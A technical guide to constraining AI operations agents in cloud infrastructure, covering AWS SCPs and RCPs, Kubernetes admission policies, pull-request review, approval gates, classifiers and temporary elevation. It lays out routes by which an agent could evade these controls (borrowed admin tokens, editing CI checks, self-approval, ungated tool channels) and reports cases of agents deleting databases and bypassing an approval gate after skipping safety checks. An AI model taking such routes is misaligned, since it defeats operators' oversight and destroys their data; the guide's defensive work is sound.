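The agent sends the first request using its own role, `agent-role-checkout`. That name does not match the recovery role, so the SCP's explicit deny applies and AWS refuses the request. AWS would have refused it even without the SCP, because the role's own policy allows nothing in RDS. The SCP matters here only if someone later broadens the role's permissions.

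Next, the agent finds an engineer's administrator token and tries again. The engineer's policy allows every action on every resource, but the SCP still applies, and AWS refuses. The agent might then try to use the token to add itself to the list of identities that may assume the recovery role, but the SCP's second statement blocks that change. It could also try to assume the role directly, and whether that works depends on the role's trust policy. If the policy trusts the whole account, any administrator can assume the role, so the shop's policy trusts only an emergency login that engineers don't use for daily work.

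The recovery role makes the third request. The deny doesn't apply to this role, `FullAWSAccess` allows the deletion at each level, and the role's own policy permits it, so AWS carries it out. AWS would refuse the request if the role's own policy didn't permit the deletion, because an exemption from a deny doesn't grant permission.

A rule like this would probably also have saved Grigorev's course database in February 2026, unless he was working under the exempt role. His `terraform destroy` would still have removed the network and servers.

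### Callers from outside the organization

An SCP covers only identities that belong to the account. Suppose the shop lets a contractor's AWS account use one of its encryption keys, and the agent finds the contractor's token. The shop's SCP would not restrict that token, but an RCP would, because it limits what anyone may do to the resource. AWS provides a sample RCP for encryption keys that denies every operation to identities outside the organization, except AWS's own services. The shop would have to add an exception for the contractor or block outsiders only from deleting keys.

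RCPs cover only some AWS services. The list in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* includes services for keys, stored secrets, file storage and logs. By August 2026 it had grown to 44 entries but still lacked RDS, AWS's relational database service, according to *AWS RCP Support by Service*, a page by the security vendor Native. The shop can therefore use an RCP to protect the keys to its database but not the database itself.

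An RCP should identify each role it exempts by its full account number. AWS's sample guardrails use a wildcard in place of the number. That is safe enough in an SCP, which applies only to the company's own accounts, but in an RCP it would also exempt a role named `recovery` in a stranger's account.

### Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes

Other platforms have similar rules, though none matches an SCP exactly.

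| Mechanism | What it can deny | What it cannot deny | Exempting a recovery role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Policy, "deny action" effect | Deletion of chosen types of resource, across many subscriptions | Actions other than deletion; deletion of data inside a resource | Exempts the resource for a time, for every identity |
| Google Cloud IAM deny policy | Listed permissions, across an organization, folder or project | Permissions that deny policies don't support | Names the exempt identity in the rule |
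| Kubernetes admission policy | Creating, changing or deleting objects, judged by their contents | Reads; anything outside the cluster | Adds a condition on the caller's name |

Google's mechanism comes closest to the shop's rule. Google Cloud checks deny policies before it looks at any permission, and one policy can block everyone except a named role, including people outside the organization. On Azure, a team that wants to exempt an identity can use a deployment stack, which manages a group of resources together and can stop anyone not on a list from deleting them. Anyone who manages the stack can change that list, so ordinary administrators shouldn't have permission to manage the stack.

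Kubernetes permissions can only grant access, so a cluster needs admission control to forbid an action. The cluster's API server runs admission control after confirming that the caller has permission. Podala Narasimha gives a sample policy that stops agents from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero, or editing the namespaces that hold the cluster's own components and the agents. The policy applies even if an agent bypasses its usual tools and calls the API server directly.

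However, the sample applies only to callers whose names begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`, the accounts in the agents' namespace. If the agent picks up an engineer's token, the API server checks the engineer's name and skips the policy. The shop should apply its deletion rule to all callers, with exceptions for the recovery identity and for the parts of Kubernetes that routinely delete objects. The rule also has to cover namespaces, because deleting a namespace removes every workload in it, and Kubernetes carries out those deletions under its own identity. A cluster administrator can still delete the admission policy first, whereas an administrator of the production account can't detach an SCP that the management account controls.

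### Gaps in the rule

AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists the main exemptions from SCPs, which bind administrators and root users in member accounts but nobody in the management account. The organization should therefore run no services in the management account and keep that account's credentials off any machine an agent can use. Someone with enough rights in that account can disable SCPs, which detaches all of them. Enabling them again restores only `FullAWSAccess`, so an engineer has to reattach the rest by hand.

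SCPs and RCPs also exempt service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. An agent can't log in as one, but it may be able to change a setting that makes a service delete something. On RDS, setting a database's backup retention to zero days deletes its automatic backups. That request uses `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, the same action used to make a database larger. The shop could allow only the deployment pipeline to modify databases, or leave the action allowed and rely on the copies in its backup account.

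AWS also doesn't check commands run inside a database against SCPs. If an agent has the database's password, only the database's own permissions can stop it from dropping the orders table.

Many companies deny deletion of any resource tagged "production", but AWS warns that not all services support conditions on tags. If a service supplies no tag to compare, the deny rule's condition isn't met and the deletion may go ahead. An administrator could also remove the tag before deleting the resource. The shop's rule avoids both problems by testing the caller's identity, which every signed request includes.

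The rule can also hinder the response to a real emergency. Suppose a database is so badly damaged that the on-call engineer wants to delete it and restore a snapshot under the same name. The SCP blocks her even if she has administrator rights or uses the account's root user. If the emergency login is broken too, somebody has to use the management account to lift the SCP. The organization should make sure at least two people can do this and have practised it.

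Finally, an AWS rule covers only AWS. It would not have protected PocketOS, whose database was at Railway, and it won't protect the shop's code on GitHub or its payment provider account. Each outside platform needs its own limit, such as deletion protection or a narrower token. If a platform offers neither, the shop can keep the platform's token behind a proxy and store a copy of the data elsewhere.

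### Adding a deny rule without an outage

A careless deny can stop a service as effectively as a deletion. The worst mistake is to replace `FullAWSAccess` at the top of the organization with a policy that contains only denies. No action is then allowed at that level, so every member account loses access to everything.

Before attaching the rule, an engineer searches the CloudTrail records for each action on the list and notes which identities used it. She finds a nightly script that deletes snapshots older than 35 days. The rule would make the script fail, and old snapshots would add to the storage bill until someone noticed. She could exempt the script's role, but then anyone who found its credentials could delete every snapshot. It's safer to have an AWS service expire the snapshots on a schedule. CloudTrail's searchable history covers only 90 days, so she also asks about yearly jobs or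 searches older stored logs.

She then tries the rule in AWS's policy simulator, which predicts a decision without sending the request. The simulator accepts a draft set of SCPs for each level, from the top of the organization to the account. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* lists the values that the simulator fills in automatically, and `aws:PrincipalArn` is not among them. The console doesn't let a user set a value that only an SCP refers to, so the engineer should run the test from the command line and supply the recovery role's name. Otherwise, the simulator may wrongly report that the rule blocks that role. The simulator doesn't test RCPs, and AWS advises checking its results against the live system.

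AWS recommends creating a separate OU for the rule and moving accounts into it one at a time or in small groups. The shop starts with staging and replaces production's account number in the rule with staging's, because otherwise the rule would also block staging's recovery role. For a week, the team deploys, rotates backups and restores a database as usual, and checks CloudTrail for "access denied" errors. RCPs need the same care, and AWS's *Resource control policy examples* also recommends reviewing which outsiders already have access. Kubernetes can run an admission policy in audit mode, which records violations without blocking them.

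When the rule reaches production, the engineer creates a disposable database, tries to delete it as an administrator, and then deletes it with the recovery role. If the rule blocks something it shouldn't, she needs to know which policy is responsible. Stella Hie, a product manager at AWS, describes a change, rolling out since early 2026, that makes the policy easier to trace from the error message. More than one policy may be blocking the request. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) describes an option added in July that repeats a simulation without a chosen policy, so before removing anything the engineer can see whether another policy would still block the request.

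## Letting the agent propose changes only through pull requests

Organization-level rules block the worst actions, but the shop still wants its agent to help with ordinary changes, such as correcting a bad setting. The agent can do this without any write access to production. The agent edits a written description of the system, a person accepts the edit, and separate software changes production to match.

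In the practice engineers call GitOps, files in a version-controlled repository describe how the production system should be set up. The agent proposes an edit to these files by opening a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the edit and approve it before it joins the main version. A controller inside the Kubernetes cluster, usually Argo CD or Flux, reads the main version every few minutes and changes the running system to match it. Only the controller needs permission to change the cluster.

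Podala Narasimha gives the agent a tool server that can do nothing in the repository except open pull requests. In the same design, when Kubernetes rejects an agent's request to delete a workload, the error message includes an instruction to open a pull request instead. This is an easy way to discourage a blocked agent from trying another credential.

### One change at the shop

Suppose checkout instances keep running out of memory and crashing, and the agent proposes raising each instance's limit from 512 to 768 megabytes.

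1. The agent edits one line on its own branch, a separate copy of the description, and opens a pull request. It attaches the memory graphs and log entries behind the proposal.
2. Automated checks confirm that the file is valid and follows the shop's policies, one of which caps every instance at two gigabytes.
3. A program compares the edited description with the running system and posts a computed plan. One setting changes on one service, all 40 instances restart in turn, and their combined limit rises by 10 gigabytes.
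4. An engineer reads the reason and the plan. She asks whether the program has a memory leak, in which case a higher limit would only delay the crashes. Once she is satisfied, she approves the request and merges it into the main branch.
5. The controller finds the merged change and applies it, starting with a canary of 2 instances. Argo CD and Flux need an add-on for this, such as Argo Rollouts or Flagger.

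For cloud resources outside Kubernetes, `terraform plan` computes the changes, and the pipeline runs `terraform apply` after the merge.

The agent's change is a normal change in ITIL terms and follows almost the same path as an engineer's, so it gets the usual history and review. Anyone who needs to undo it can revert the edit and let the controller restore the old setting.

### Ways around the review

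The controller applies whatever is on the main branch, so permission to merge into that branch is also permission to change production. The shop therefore blocks direct pushes to the branch and requires an approval and passing checks for every change. These rules also apply to administrators.

The agent could still edit the checks instead of satisfying them. The pipeline files that define the checks usually sit in the same repository as the code being tested, and GitHub normally runs a pull request's checks from the version in that pull request. Agents often edit these files for ordinary reasons. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied pull requests from June and July 2025 in popular open-source projects. More than 70% of the agent pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure also changed pipeline files. GitHub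 tells reviewers to be especially alert to edits in `.github/workflows/`, the directory for its pipeline files.

Blocking agents from the file format would block too much. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) counted 8,031 agent pull requests that changed YAML files, out of 33,596, and YAML holds many ordinary settings as well as pipelines. The shop instead requires particular owners to approve particular files. It lists them in a file called `CODEOWNERS` and turns on the branch rule that enforces the list:

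```
*             @shop/operations
/.github/     @shop/platform-leads
/policies/    @shop/platform-leads
/databases/   @shop/database-team
```

If several lines match a file, the last one applies. GitHub reads the list from the main branch, so a pull request can't change its own owners. The shop also keeps its most important checks in another repository, where the agent can't write.

An agent could also get around review by approving its own pull request from a second account. GitHub's hosted coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge anything. GitHub also stops the person who asked the agent for a pull request from approving it, because otherwise one engineer could get any change into production by having the agent write it. A team that runs its own agent needs equivalent limits, starting with an agent account that can't approve pull requests.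 The agent may still be able to approve as an engineer if it finds her token, but one token isn't enough if the team requires two approvals.

New commits should cancel earlier approvals, or the agent could add an unreviewed edit to an approved pull request. Teams should also limit who can dismiss a reviewer's objection. According to the newsletter Main Branch, anyone with write access could do this under GitHub's repository rules until a recent update let teams choose who can.

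Automatic merging accepts a pull request as soon as it meets the branch's requirements, so if the only requirement is passing tests, nobody has to review the change. Even a required approval no longer guarantees a human reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let the company's AI reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. In August, GitHub (2026) had extended AI review to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. The shop allows AI approval only for documentation and requires approval from an owner on an all-human team for everything the controller applies.

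The pipeline is also a risk, because it usually has far wider rights than the agent. If it runs code from an unreviewed pull request, that code can use those rights. By default, GitHub's workflows don't run on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button. This wait slows down testing, so GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes it. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

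Computing a Terraform plan carries a similar risk, because a description can name programs for Terraform to run. The shop therefore gives the pipeline two roles. The role for computing plans is read-only, though it may still expose passwords in Terraform's state file. The role for applying changes has a trust policy that accepts only jobs on the main branch, and its permissions exclude anything the pipeline never needs, such as deleting backups. The Kubernetes controller likewise gets rights only in the namespaces it manages.

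### Small edits that delete data

A reviewer can agree with every line of an edit and still miss its effect. Suppose a security scan finds that the orders database is unencrypted, and the agent adds `storage_encrypted = true` to its Terraform description. AWS can't encrypt an existing RDS database in place, so Terraform plans to delete the database and create an empty, encrypted one. The shop's organization-level rule would block the deletion, but the pipeline might have made other changes by then, so rejecting the pull request is better.

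In Kubernetes, removing or moving a file can delete a running service if the controller is set to prune (delete objects that no longer appear in the description). The controller deletes them under its own identity, so an admission policy that covers only the agents' accounts won't stop the deletion. The shop turns pruning off for anything that stores data.

Terraform has a setting called `prevent_destroy` that rejects any plan to destroy a resource. But the setting is part of the resource's description, so an edit that removes the whole description removes the protection with it. A separate check on the computed plan avoids this weakness:

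```sh
terraform plan -out=plan.bin
terraform show -json plan.bin | jq -e '
  [ .resource_changes[]?
    | select(.type | IN("aws_db_instance", "aws_ebs_volume", "aws_s3_bucket"))
    | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) ]
  | length == 0'
```

The first command saves the plan. The second fails if the plan deletes a database, disk volume or storage bucket. It also fails on replacements, because Terraform records each one as a deletion and a creation. The shop has to add every other type of resource that holds data to this check.

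After the merge, the pipeline should apply the saved plan, so that production gets the changes the engineer approved. If the state file has changed since the plan was made, Terraform will not apply it, and the pipeline has to create a new plan and repeat the check and approval. Every check examines the deletions Terraform plans to make, a step that Grigorev skipped.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

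Most of these settings depend on a person reading the change, and agents can write changes faster than people can read them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues plan for up to four times as many code changes at Google, which is a target rather than a measured increase. They warn that line-by-line review can't keep up with such growth, and that reviewers who attempt it will tire and approve changes without properly reading them.

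Evidence from another company suggests the warning is justified. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
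|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so the company saw no sudden drop in quality, though He et al. caution that this measure misses incidents and many defects. Even though the share fell, the number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 40%, and an operations team has to deal with each one.

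*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company in July and August. Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Most who used AI for reviewing thought it made their reviews better and faster, but they had no less difficulty keeping up. The response rate was only 9%, and developers with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

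It is less clear whether each agent-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

Infrastructure changes may get even less attention. In Soualhi and Suleiman's two samples, 43% and 56% of the agent pull requests that mixed application and infrastructure code merged without a review or comment from anyone else, typically in about half an hour. For similar requests written by people, the figure was 19%. The data can't show whether the engineer who asked for a change read it before merging. The 56% figure also comes from only 80 requests, and agents have changed a great deal since mid-2025.

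Google mainly proposes that engineers review designs, intent and policies instead of individual lines. This suits infrastructure well, because reviewers can see an edit's effect in a short computed plan. A policy such as the two-gigabyte cap needs one careful review and then applies to every request. Newman and colleagues found that reviewers were already paying more attention to intent and design. But intent is hard to review when authors can't explain their changes, and 49% of respondents said such authors had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common.

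At the shop, the engineer who gave the agent its task must read the pull request before anyone else and be able to explain it. This fits the survey, in which developers rated moving work back to authors among the most helpful strategies. The shop also limits the agent to five open pull requests at a time so that it can't flood the queue.

Google also requires one agent to write the code and a second, isolated agent to write its tests or review it. If one agent did both, a wrong assumption in the code could reappear in the tests, which would then pass. Two agents that use the same model may still make the same mistake, so risky changes still need a human reviewer.

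Google expects fixed waiting times in canaries to become a bottleneck and wants rollouts whose speed depends on automated measurements of production. A small service can't speed up as much because its canaries get less traffic. If a fault spoils one order in a hundred, the shop's canary must handle about 300 orders, which takes 50 minutes, to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. Forty such canaries in a row would take 33 hours, so the shop couldn't test 40 changes a day this way. It could shorten each canary by using more instances, but a bad change would then affect more customers.

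### Rolling back one change among many

More frequent changes also make rollback harder. Suppose the shop merges ten changes in an eight-hour day and takes two hours to notice a fault. By then, it will usually have merged two or three more changes, or ten if it merges four times as often. Returning to the last version known to work would undo those changes too, perhaps including a security patch. Google calls this the "intervening pull request" problem.

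With GitOps, an engineer can often revert one settings change and keep the later ones, unless those depend on it. A fault in the checkout program is harder to isolate, because each new version also contains the earlier changes. Google recommends feature flags, which are settings that turn off one piece of code without a new release, but they work only if someone put that code behind a flag beforehand. Google also suggests having AI quickly write and deploy a patch for the fault, but the team would then have to review another agent-written change during an outage.

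### When a pull request is too slow

Suppose a wrong setting stops every payment at night. The checks take 5 minutes, and the on-call engineer needs 10 minutes to wake up and review the fix. The controller then takes 3 minutes to find the fix, and the canary takes 10. In those 28 minutes the shop loses 3,360 orders, about two-thirds of its monthly error budget. If the fix only restores a setting that worked yesterday, the shop could skip the canary and start the controller at once, but it would still lose 1,800 orders in the other 15 minutes.

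The delay is much longer if nobody is waiting to review the request. When people reviewed agents' mixed requests, the median time to merge was 16 hours in one of Soualhi and Suleiman's two samples and 50 hours in the other. Those reviewers were open-source maintainers, who are not on call for a production service such as a shop's checkout.

Some repairs require no edit to the description. Restarting an instance or clearing the cache leaves the intended settings unchanged, so the shop lets its agent do both directly. An outage may also affect the repository or the controller, in which case no pull request can reach production.

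Direct changes can conflict with the controller. If the agent adds ten checkout instances during a busy hour, a controller set to correct every difference will soon remove them. The shop therefore configures the controller to ignore the number of instances. For other urgent repairs, an engineer pauses the controller, makes the change by hand and records it in the repository before restarting the controller. If she forgets to record it, the controller will undo her repair when it restarts, perhaps hours after the incident seemed over.

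## Approving single actions before they run

Direct actions such as restarting a server, moving traffic away from it or removing spare instances leave no edited file for a colleague to review. If the operations team wants a person to decide on them, it needs an approval gate. The agent submits the action, and a program outside the model holds it until an authorized person or a policy check approves it. On the shop's list, removing checkout instances in production needs this approval.

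### Review and Autonomous modes in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has two run modes. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, an agent in Review mode investigates a fault, proposes a repair and waits for someone to click "Approve" or "Deny". In Autonomous mode it makes the repair immediately and reports it afterward. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and Autonomous for staging.

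A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan and scheduled task has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous. An engineer who checks only the agent's general setting could miss a plan that restarts production servers without approval. Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, so Review mode does little to prevent data leaks.

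Microsoft provides three user roles for its agent. A Reader can only look at the agent's work, a Standard User can also ask it to act, and only an Administrator can approve an action. The server rejects an approval from anyone who isn't an Administrator, even if the web page shows them a working approval button. This check has to be on the server because a program, including an agent with a shell, can send requests to the server without opening the web page.

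These roles are awkward for a small team. Microsoft suggests the Standard User role for first responders and the Administrator role for managers and incident commanders, so the shop's on-call engineer would have to wake a manager to approve a restart. If the shop makes her an Administrator instead, she can also change the agent's settings and remove its safeguards.

Approval determines whether the agent should act, and permission determines whether it can. Microsoft requires both for a change:

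| Run mode | The agent's identity has permission | The agent's identity lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Waits for approval, then makes the change | Asks to use a person's rights temporarily |
| Autonomous | Makes the change immediately | Asks to use a person's rights temporarily |

Approval gates and limited permissions can each make up for a mistake in the other. If an administrator approves a database deletion by accident, an agent whose identity lacks permission to delete databases still can't carry it out. If someone gives that identity too many permissions, the approval gate still holds the deletion until a person has seen it.

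### Tool permissions and hooks

In 2026, Microsoft added finer controls. Its *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that allow a tool, deny it or ask for approval, based on the tool's name and, for commands, its arguments. For example, an administrator could deny every `kubectl delete` command. The agent's software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules.

Under this order, an allow rule overrides an ask rule and skips approval even in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, actions that match an ask rule are approved automatically. Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, which suggests that a Standard User who isn't allowed to approve an action could still waive the approval. A team should test this with a Standard User's account. For anything the agent must never do, the team should use a global deny rule, which no allow rule can override.

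A hook is a script or model prompt that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. If a script that runs before a tool call returns "ask", the agent waits for a person's approval in either run mode, regardless of the tool rules. This makes a hook more reliable than an ask rule. But a script can also return "allow", which overrides even a global deny, so the operations team should let very few people write hooks.

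Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* lists several ways a hook can fail. If a script crashes, the tool call goes ahead unless the team has set `failMode` to `block`. A hook written as a model prompt can't request approval, and if it tries, the action runs. A hook that runs after a tool call is too late to prevent damage. Microsoft used such a hook to block dangerous commands in a March 2026 walkthrough, but its documentation now recommends them only for auditing. Blocklists are also unreliable, because a script that looks for `rm -rf` misses `rm -r -f`, which deletes the same files.

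An agent may also reach the same result by a route that has no gate. In an August 2026 engineering post, Microsoft describes how its controls blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could still carry it out through another channel that bypassed the hooks. Microsoft has closed that gap. A gate is most reliable when it holds the only credential for the action, because the agent then cannot carry it out any other way.

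### What the approver needs to see

Microsoft's sample request lists a production server, its high memory use, the proposed restart and the expected downtime of 30 to 60 seconds. That may be enough information to approve a restart, but other actions need more detail.

Suppose the shop's orders database accepts 500 connections, and each of the 40 checkout instances holds 12 of them. With 480 connections in use, the agent proposes removing six instances. The approver should see something like this:

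```text
Command   kubectl scale deployment/checkout -n checkout
          --current-replicas=40 --replicas=34
Target    Production cluster, checkout service
Reason    Agent's claim: database has only 20 connections left
          Evidence: connection count at 14:08 (query attached)
Dry run   Accepted; instances would go from 40 to 34
Effect    Capacity falls from 160 to 136 orders a minute; demand is 120
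Way back  Scale from 34 to 40; takes about a minute
Valid     Until 14:20, for one run
```

The approval gate should fill in every line of the approval request except the reason, using live measurements and the actual action the agent requested. If the agent writes the whole approval request, a mistaken agent will describe its mistake as a sensible repair. Grigorev relied on the agent's explanation when he approved deleting his course platform.

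The agent has to supply the reason for its action, so the approver needs the evidence behind that reason, including any checks that failed. Microsoft required one of its agents to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. Once, the logging service failed when the agent had finished only three. The agent matched the situation to one in its memory where a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down through a path with no approval gate. An approver who saw "3 of 5 checks completed" would have had a clear reason to refuse.

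Dry runs vary by tool in how much they check. For AWS's server commands, a dry run only checks whether the caller has permission. A server-side dry run in Kubernetes also tests the request against the cluster's admission policies, without saving the result. Terraform computes a list of the changes it would make. None of these can predict whether a change will stop customers from paying. For someone approving a restart, the number of healthy instances is more useful than a dry run.

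Production can also change between the dry run and the approval. With the `--current-replicas=40` option, the command fails if the service no longer has 40 instances.

### Tying the approval to one exact action

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gate for agents and explains what can go wrong after a person has approved an action. In one example, an agent has approval to remove a test machine from service but presents that approval with a different target, a production database machine. A gate that checks only whether the agent has approval for this kind of action would let the request through.

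In another example, the agent sends an approved command, the connection times out, and the agent can't tell whether the command took effect. If it tries again, it may make the change twice. If the shop's command were "remove six instances", a second run would leave 28, which can process only 112 of the 120 orders arriving each minute. "Set the number to 34" is safer because repeating it changes nothing.

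In KedgeFlow, an approval produces a signed grant for one action with its exact target and parameters. The grant expires at a set time and works only once. The agent presents it to a gateway, a separate program that holds the production credentials, and the gateway compares the grant with the request. Before sending the command, the gateway marks the grant as used in a record that all gateways share, so that two agents can't use it at the same time. The grant stays used even if the response never arrives. The agent can check what happened, but another attempt needs a new approval.

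Approvals need an expiry time because the conditions that justify them can change. Removing six instances may be reasonable at 14:10 but harmful at 18:00, when the evening's orders arrive.

He and Yu tested the design on one computer, with a shared record spread over three copies of a database and a mock target in place of a real service. A script played the part of the compromised agent, so the tests don't measure how often a model misbehaves. All 58 tests passed:

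| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 or 128 simultaneous attempts to claim each of 82 grants (6,560 attempts) | Exactly one attempt succeeded for each grant |
| 32 simultaneous calls through the gateway with one grant | One change to the mock target |
| A changed target or changed parameters after approval | Refused, with the grant still unused |
| A second call after a lost response | Refused; the target had changed once |
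| A harmful action under a deliberately permissive policy | Carried out |

The last result shows that exact matching can't correct a bad approval. He and Yu also did not test what happens when a machine crashes partway through a request, and the design does not coordinate separate approvals. For example, if a service needs two of its three machines and two people each approve removing a different one, each decision looks reasonable alone, but together they stop the service. The target itself has to check the minimum when the change happens.

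Commercial products now have similar limits. AWS DevOps Agent receives credentials only for the operation a person has approved. Microsoft says that instead of a credential, its agent gets a placeholder that is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the requests. If the shop's agent makes 60 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, someone spends two hours a day checking them. An engineer with other work to do will soon start approving them after a glance.

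Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Most of those commands may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers stronger evidence from an experiment in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

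The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live shop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, and the shop's 60 requests a day would exceed the 50 prompts at which the testers did worst.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces many prompts with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether each riskier action may run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to allow a bad action. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

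| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% allowed | 17% allowed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% allowed | 5.7% allowed |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an operations team, but it represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

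In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Suppose 1 in 100 of the shop's requests, or 18 a month, were dangerous. An engineer who did no better than the testers would approve about 16 of them, while a classifier that misses 11% to 17% would allow two or three. Two or three deleted databases a month would still ruin the shop. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

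### Asking for fewer approvals

One remedy is to ask for approval only when an action needs a decision. Microsoft's SRE Agent team says its current production rule lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. The team considers this safe but too uniform, because the same command can be routine on a test machine and disastrous on a critical one.

Suppose all 60 of the shop's requests come from a similar rule. Forty are for restarts, cache clearances and added instances, which the shop's own list allows without approval. Checking the other 20 would take 40 minutes.

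Of those 20, suppose 14 remove instances after busy periods. A policy check can approve these if at least 30 instances remain, demand is low and no sale is due within the hour. Unlike a tired reviewer, the check applies the same limits to every request. But it can only test conditions that somebody thought to include, so the shop sends anything outside them to a person. The remaining six requests take 12 minutes a day. Even if the engineer spent five minutes on each, they would take only half an hour.

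Batches can also save time. If an agent needs to move traffic away from eight servers for maintenance, an engineer can approve one list of eight exact commands. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual prompts, perhaps because people examine larger decisions more carefully or because plans give them more to disagree with. The approval should cover only the listed commands, because approving a general plan such as "do the maintenance" would leave every later command unchecked. The batch should stop if any command fails.

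The shop can keep human approval and add a classifier only to stop actions that would otherwise run automatically. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would unnecessarily interrupt about two of the 500 automatic actions each day. The six consequential requests would still go to an engineer.

Microsoft is building a more ambitious version, in which a guard outside the agent scores each action by its operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions would run unattended, and actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would wait for a person's approval. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. Teams can also make the action itself safer. For example, the agent can move traffic away from a server and keep the server running for an hour before shutting it down. Moving the traffic is then easy to reverse and may not need approval.

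Microsoft advises watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then removing the gate for requests that people always approve by switching them to Autonomous. But engineers who have stopped reading requests also approve everything, so a perfect approval record does not prove that the requests are safe. The shop can test whether engineers are still reading by occasionally adding a harmful request, such as reducing checkout to three instances, that the gate will not run even if it is approved. If engineers approve it, their earlier approvals are not a good reason to remove the gate.

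## Temporary elevation and break-glass access

Approving an action doesn't help if the agent lacks permission to carry it out. The shop's agent can't enlarge the orders database, although it might need to when the disk is nearly full. Adding that permission to its role would give it standing access (permission that is always on) for a task that comes up perhaps twice a year.

Just-in-time elevation grants extra rights for a limited time to do one planned task, usually after someone approves. Break-glass access is for emergencies when the normal route is unavailable or too slow. It bypasses the usual controls, sets off alarms and leads to a review. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary elevation for most incidents and break-glass access for cases such as a failed login system.

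### How people get temporary rights

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a typical system for just-in-time elevation. An administrator creates an entitlement, which lists who may ask for access, which roles they can get, the longest they can keep them and who must approve. An engineer requests a grant under that entitlement. Once she has the approvals, the system adds the roles to her account and removes them when the time is up. She can also end the grant early.

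Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* sets out the company's rules for this system, though parts of it are still worded as a proposal. Previously, every developer, including those who never deployed anything, had permanent owner rights in every project. Under the new rules, developers can only read production by default. On weekdays, they can get rights to change existing infrastructure for up to eight hours if a colleague approves. Changing permissions and secrets requires a separate entitlement, which lasts up to one hour.

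At night, Emarsys lets on-call engineers take full rights for two hours without approval. It calls this break-glass access, but the request still goes through Google's access system, so it would fail if that system went down.

### How people break the glass

Google's version of break-glass access bypasses the authorization system completely. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, gives the example of a bad update that makes the system refuse everyone. It recommends restricting break-glass access to the SRE team, monitoring every use and testing the mechanism regularly. If access doesn't normally depend on location, the emergency route should work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security. A team might review the past week's uses at its regular meeting, partly to find repairs that need a safer tool.

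On AWS, a company can create emergency users and put a role in every account that only those users can assume. AWS's *Break glass access* says this role must work despite service control policies, which is why the shop's deletion rule exempts its `recovery` role. AWS advises setting up emergency access before a disruption, because engineers may not have the access to create it during one. Google Cloud recommends emergency users that aren't tied to a particular employee and don't sign in through the company's single sign-on, so that they still work when it fails.

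### Elevating an agent for one task

Google Cloud already lets agents request temporary roles. On AWS, the shop can build the same process into the credential broker that issues its agent's tokens:

1. **Eligibility.** Engineers list the tasks for which the agent may request extra rights, with a maximum duration for each. Enlarging the orders database is on the list, and deleting it is not.
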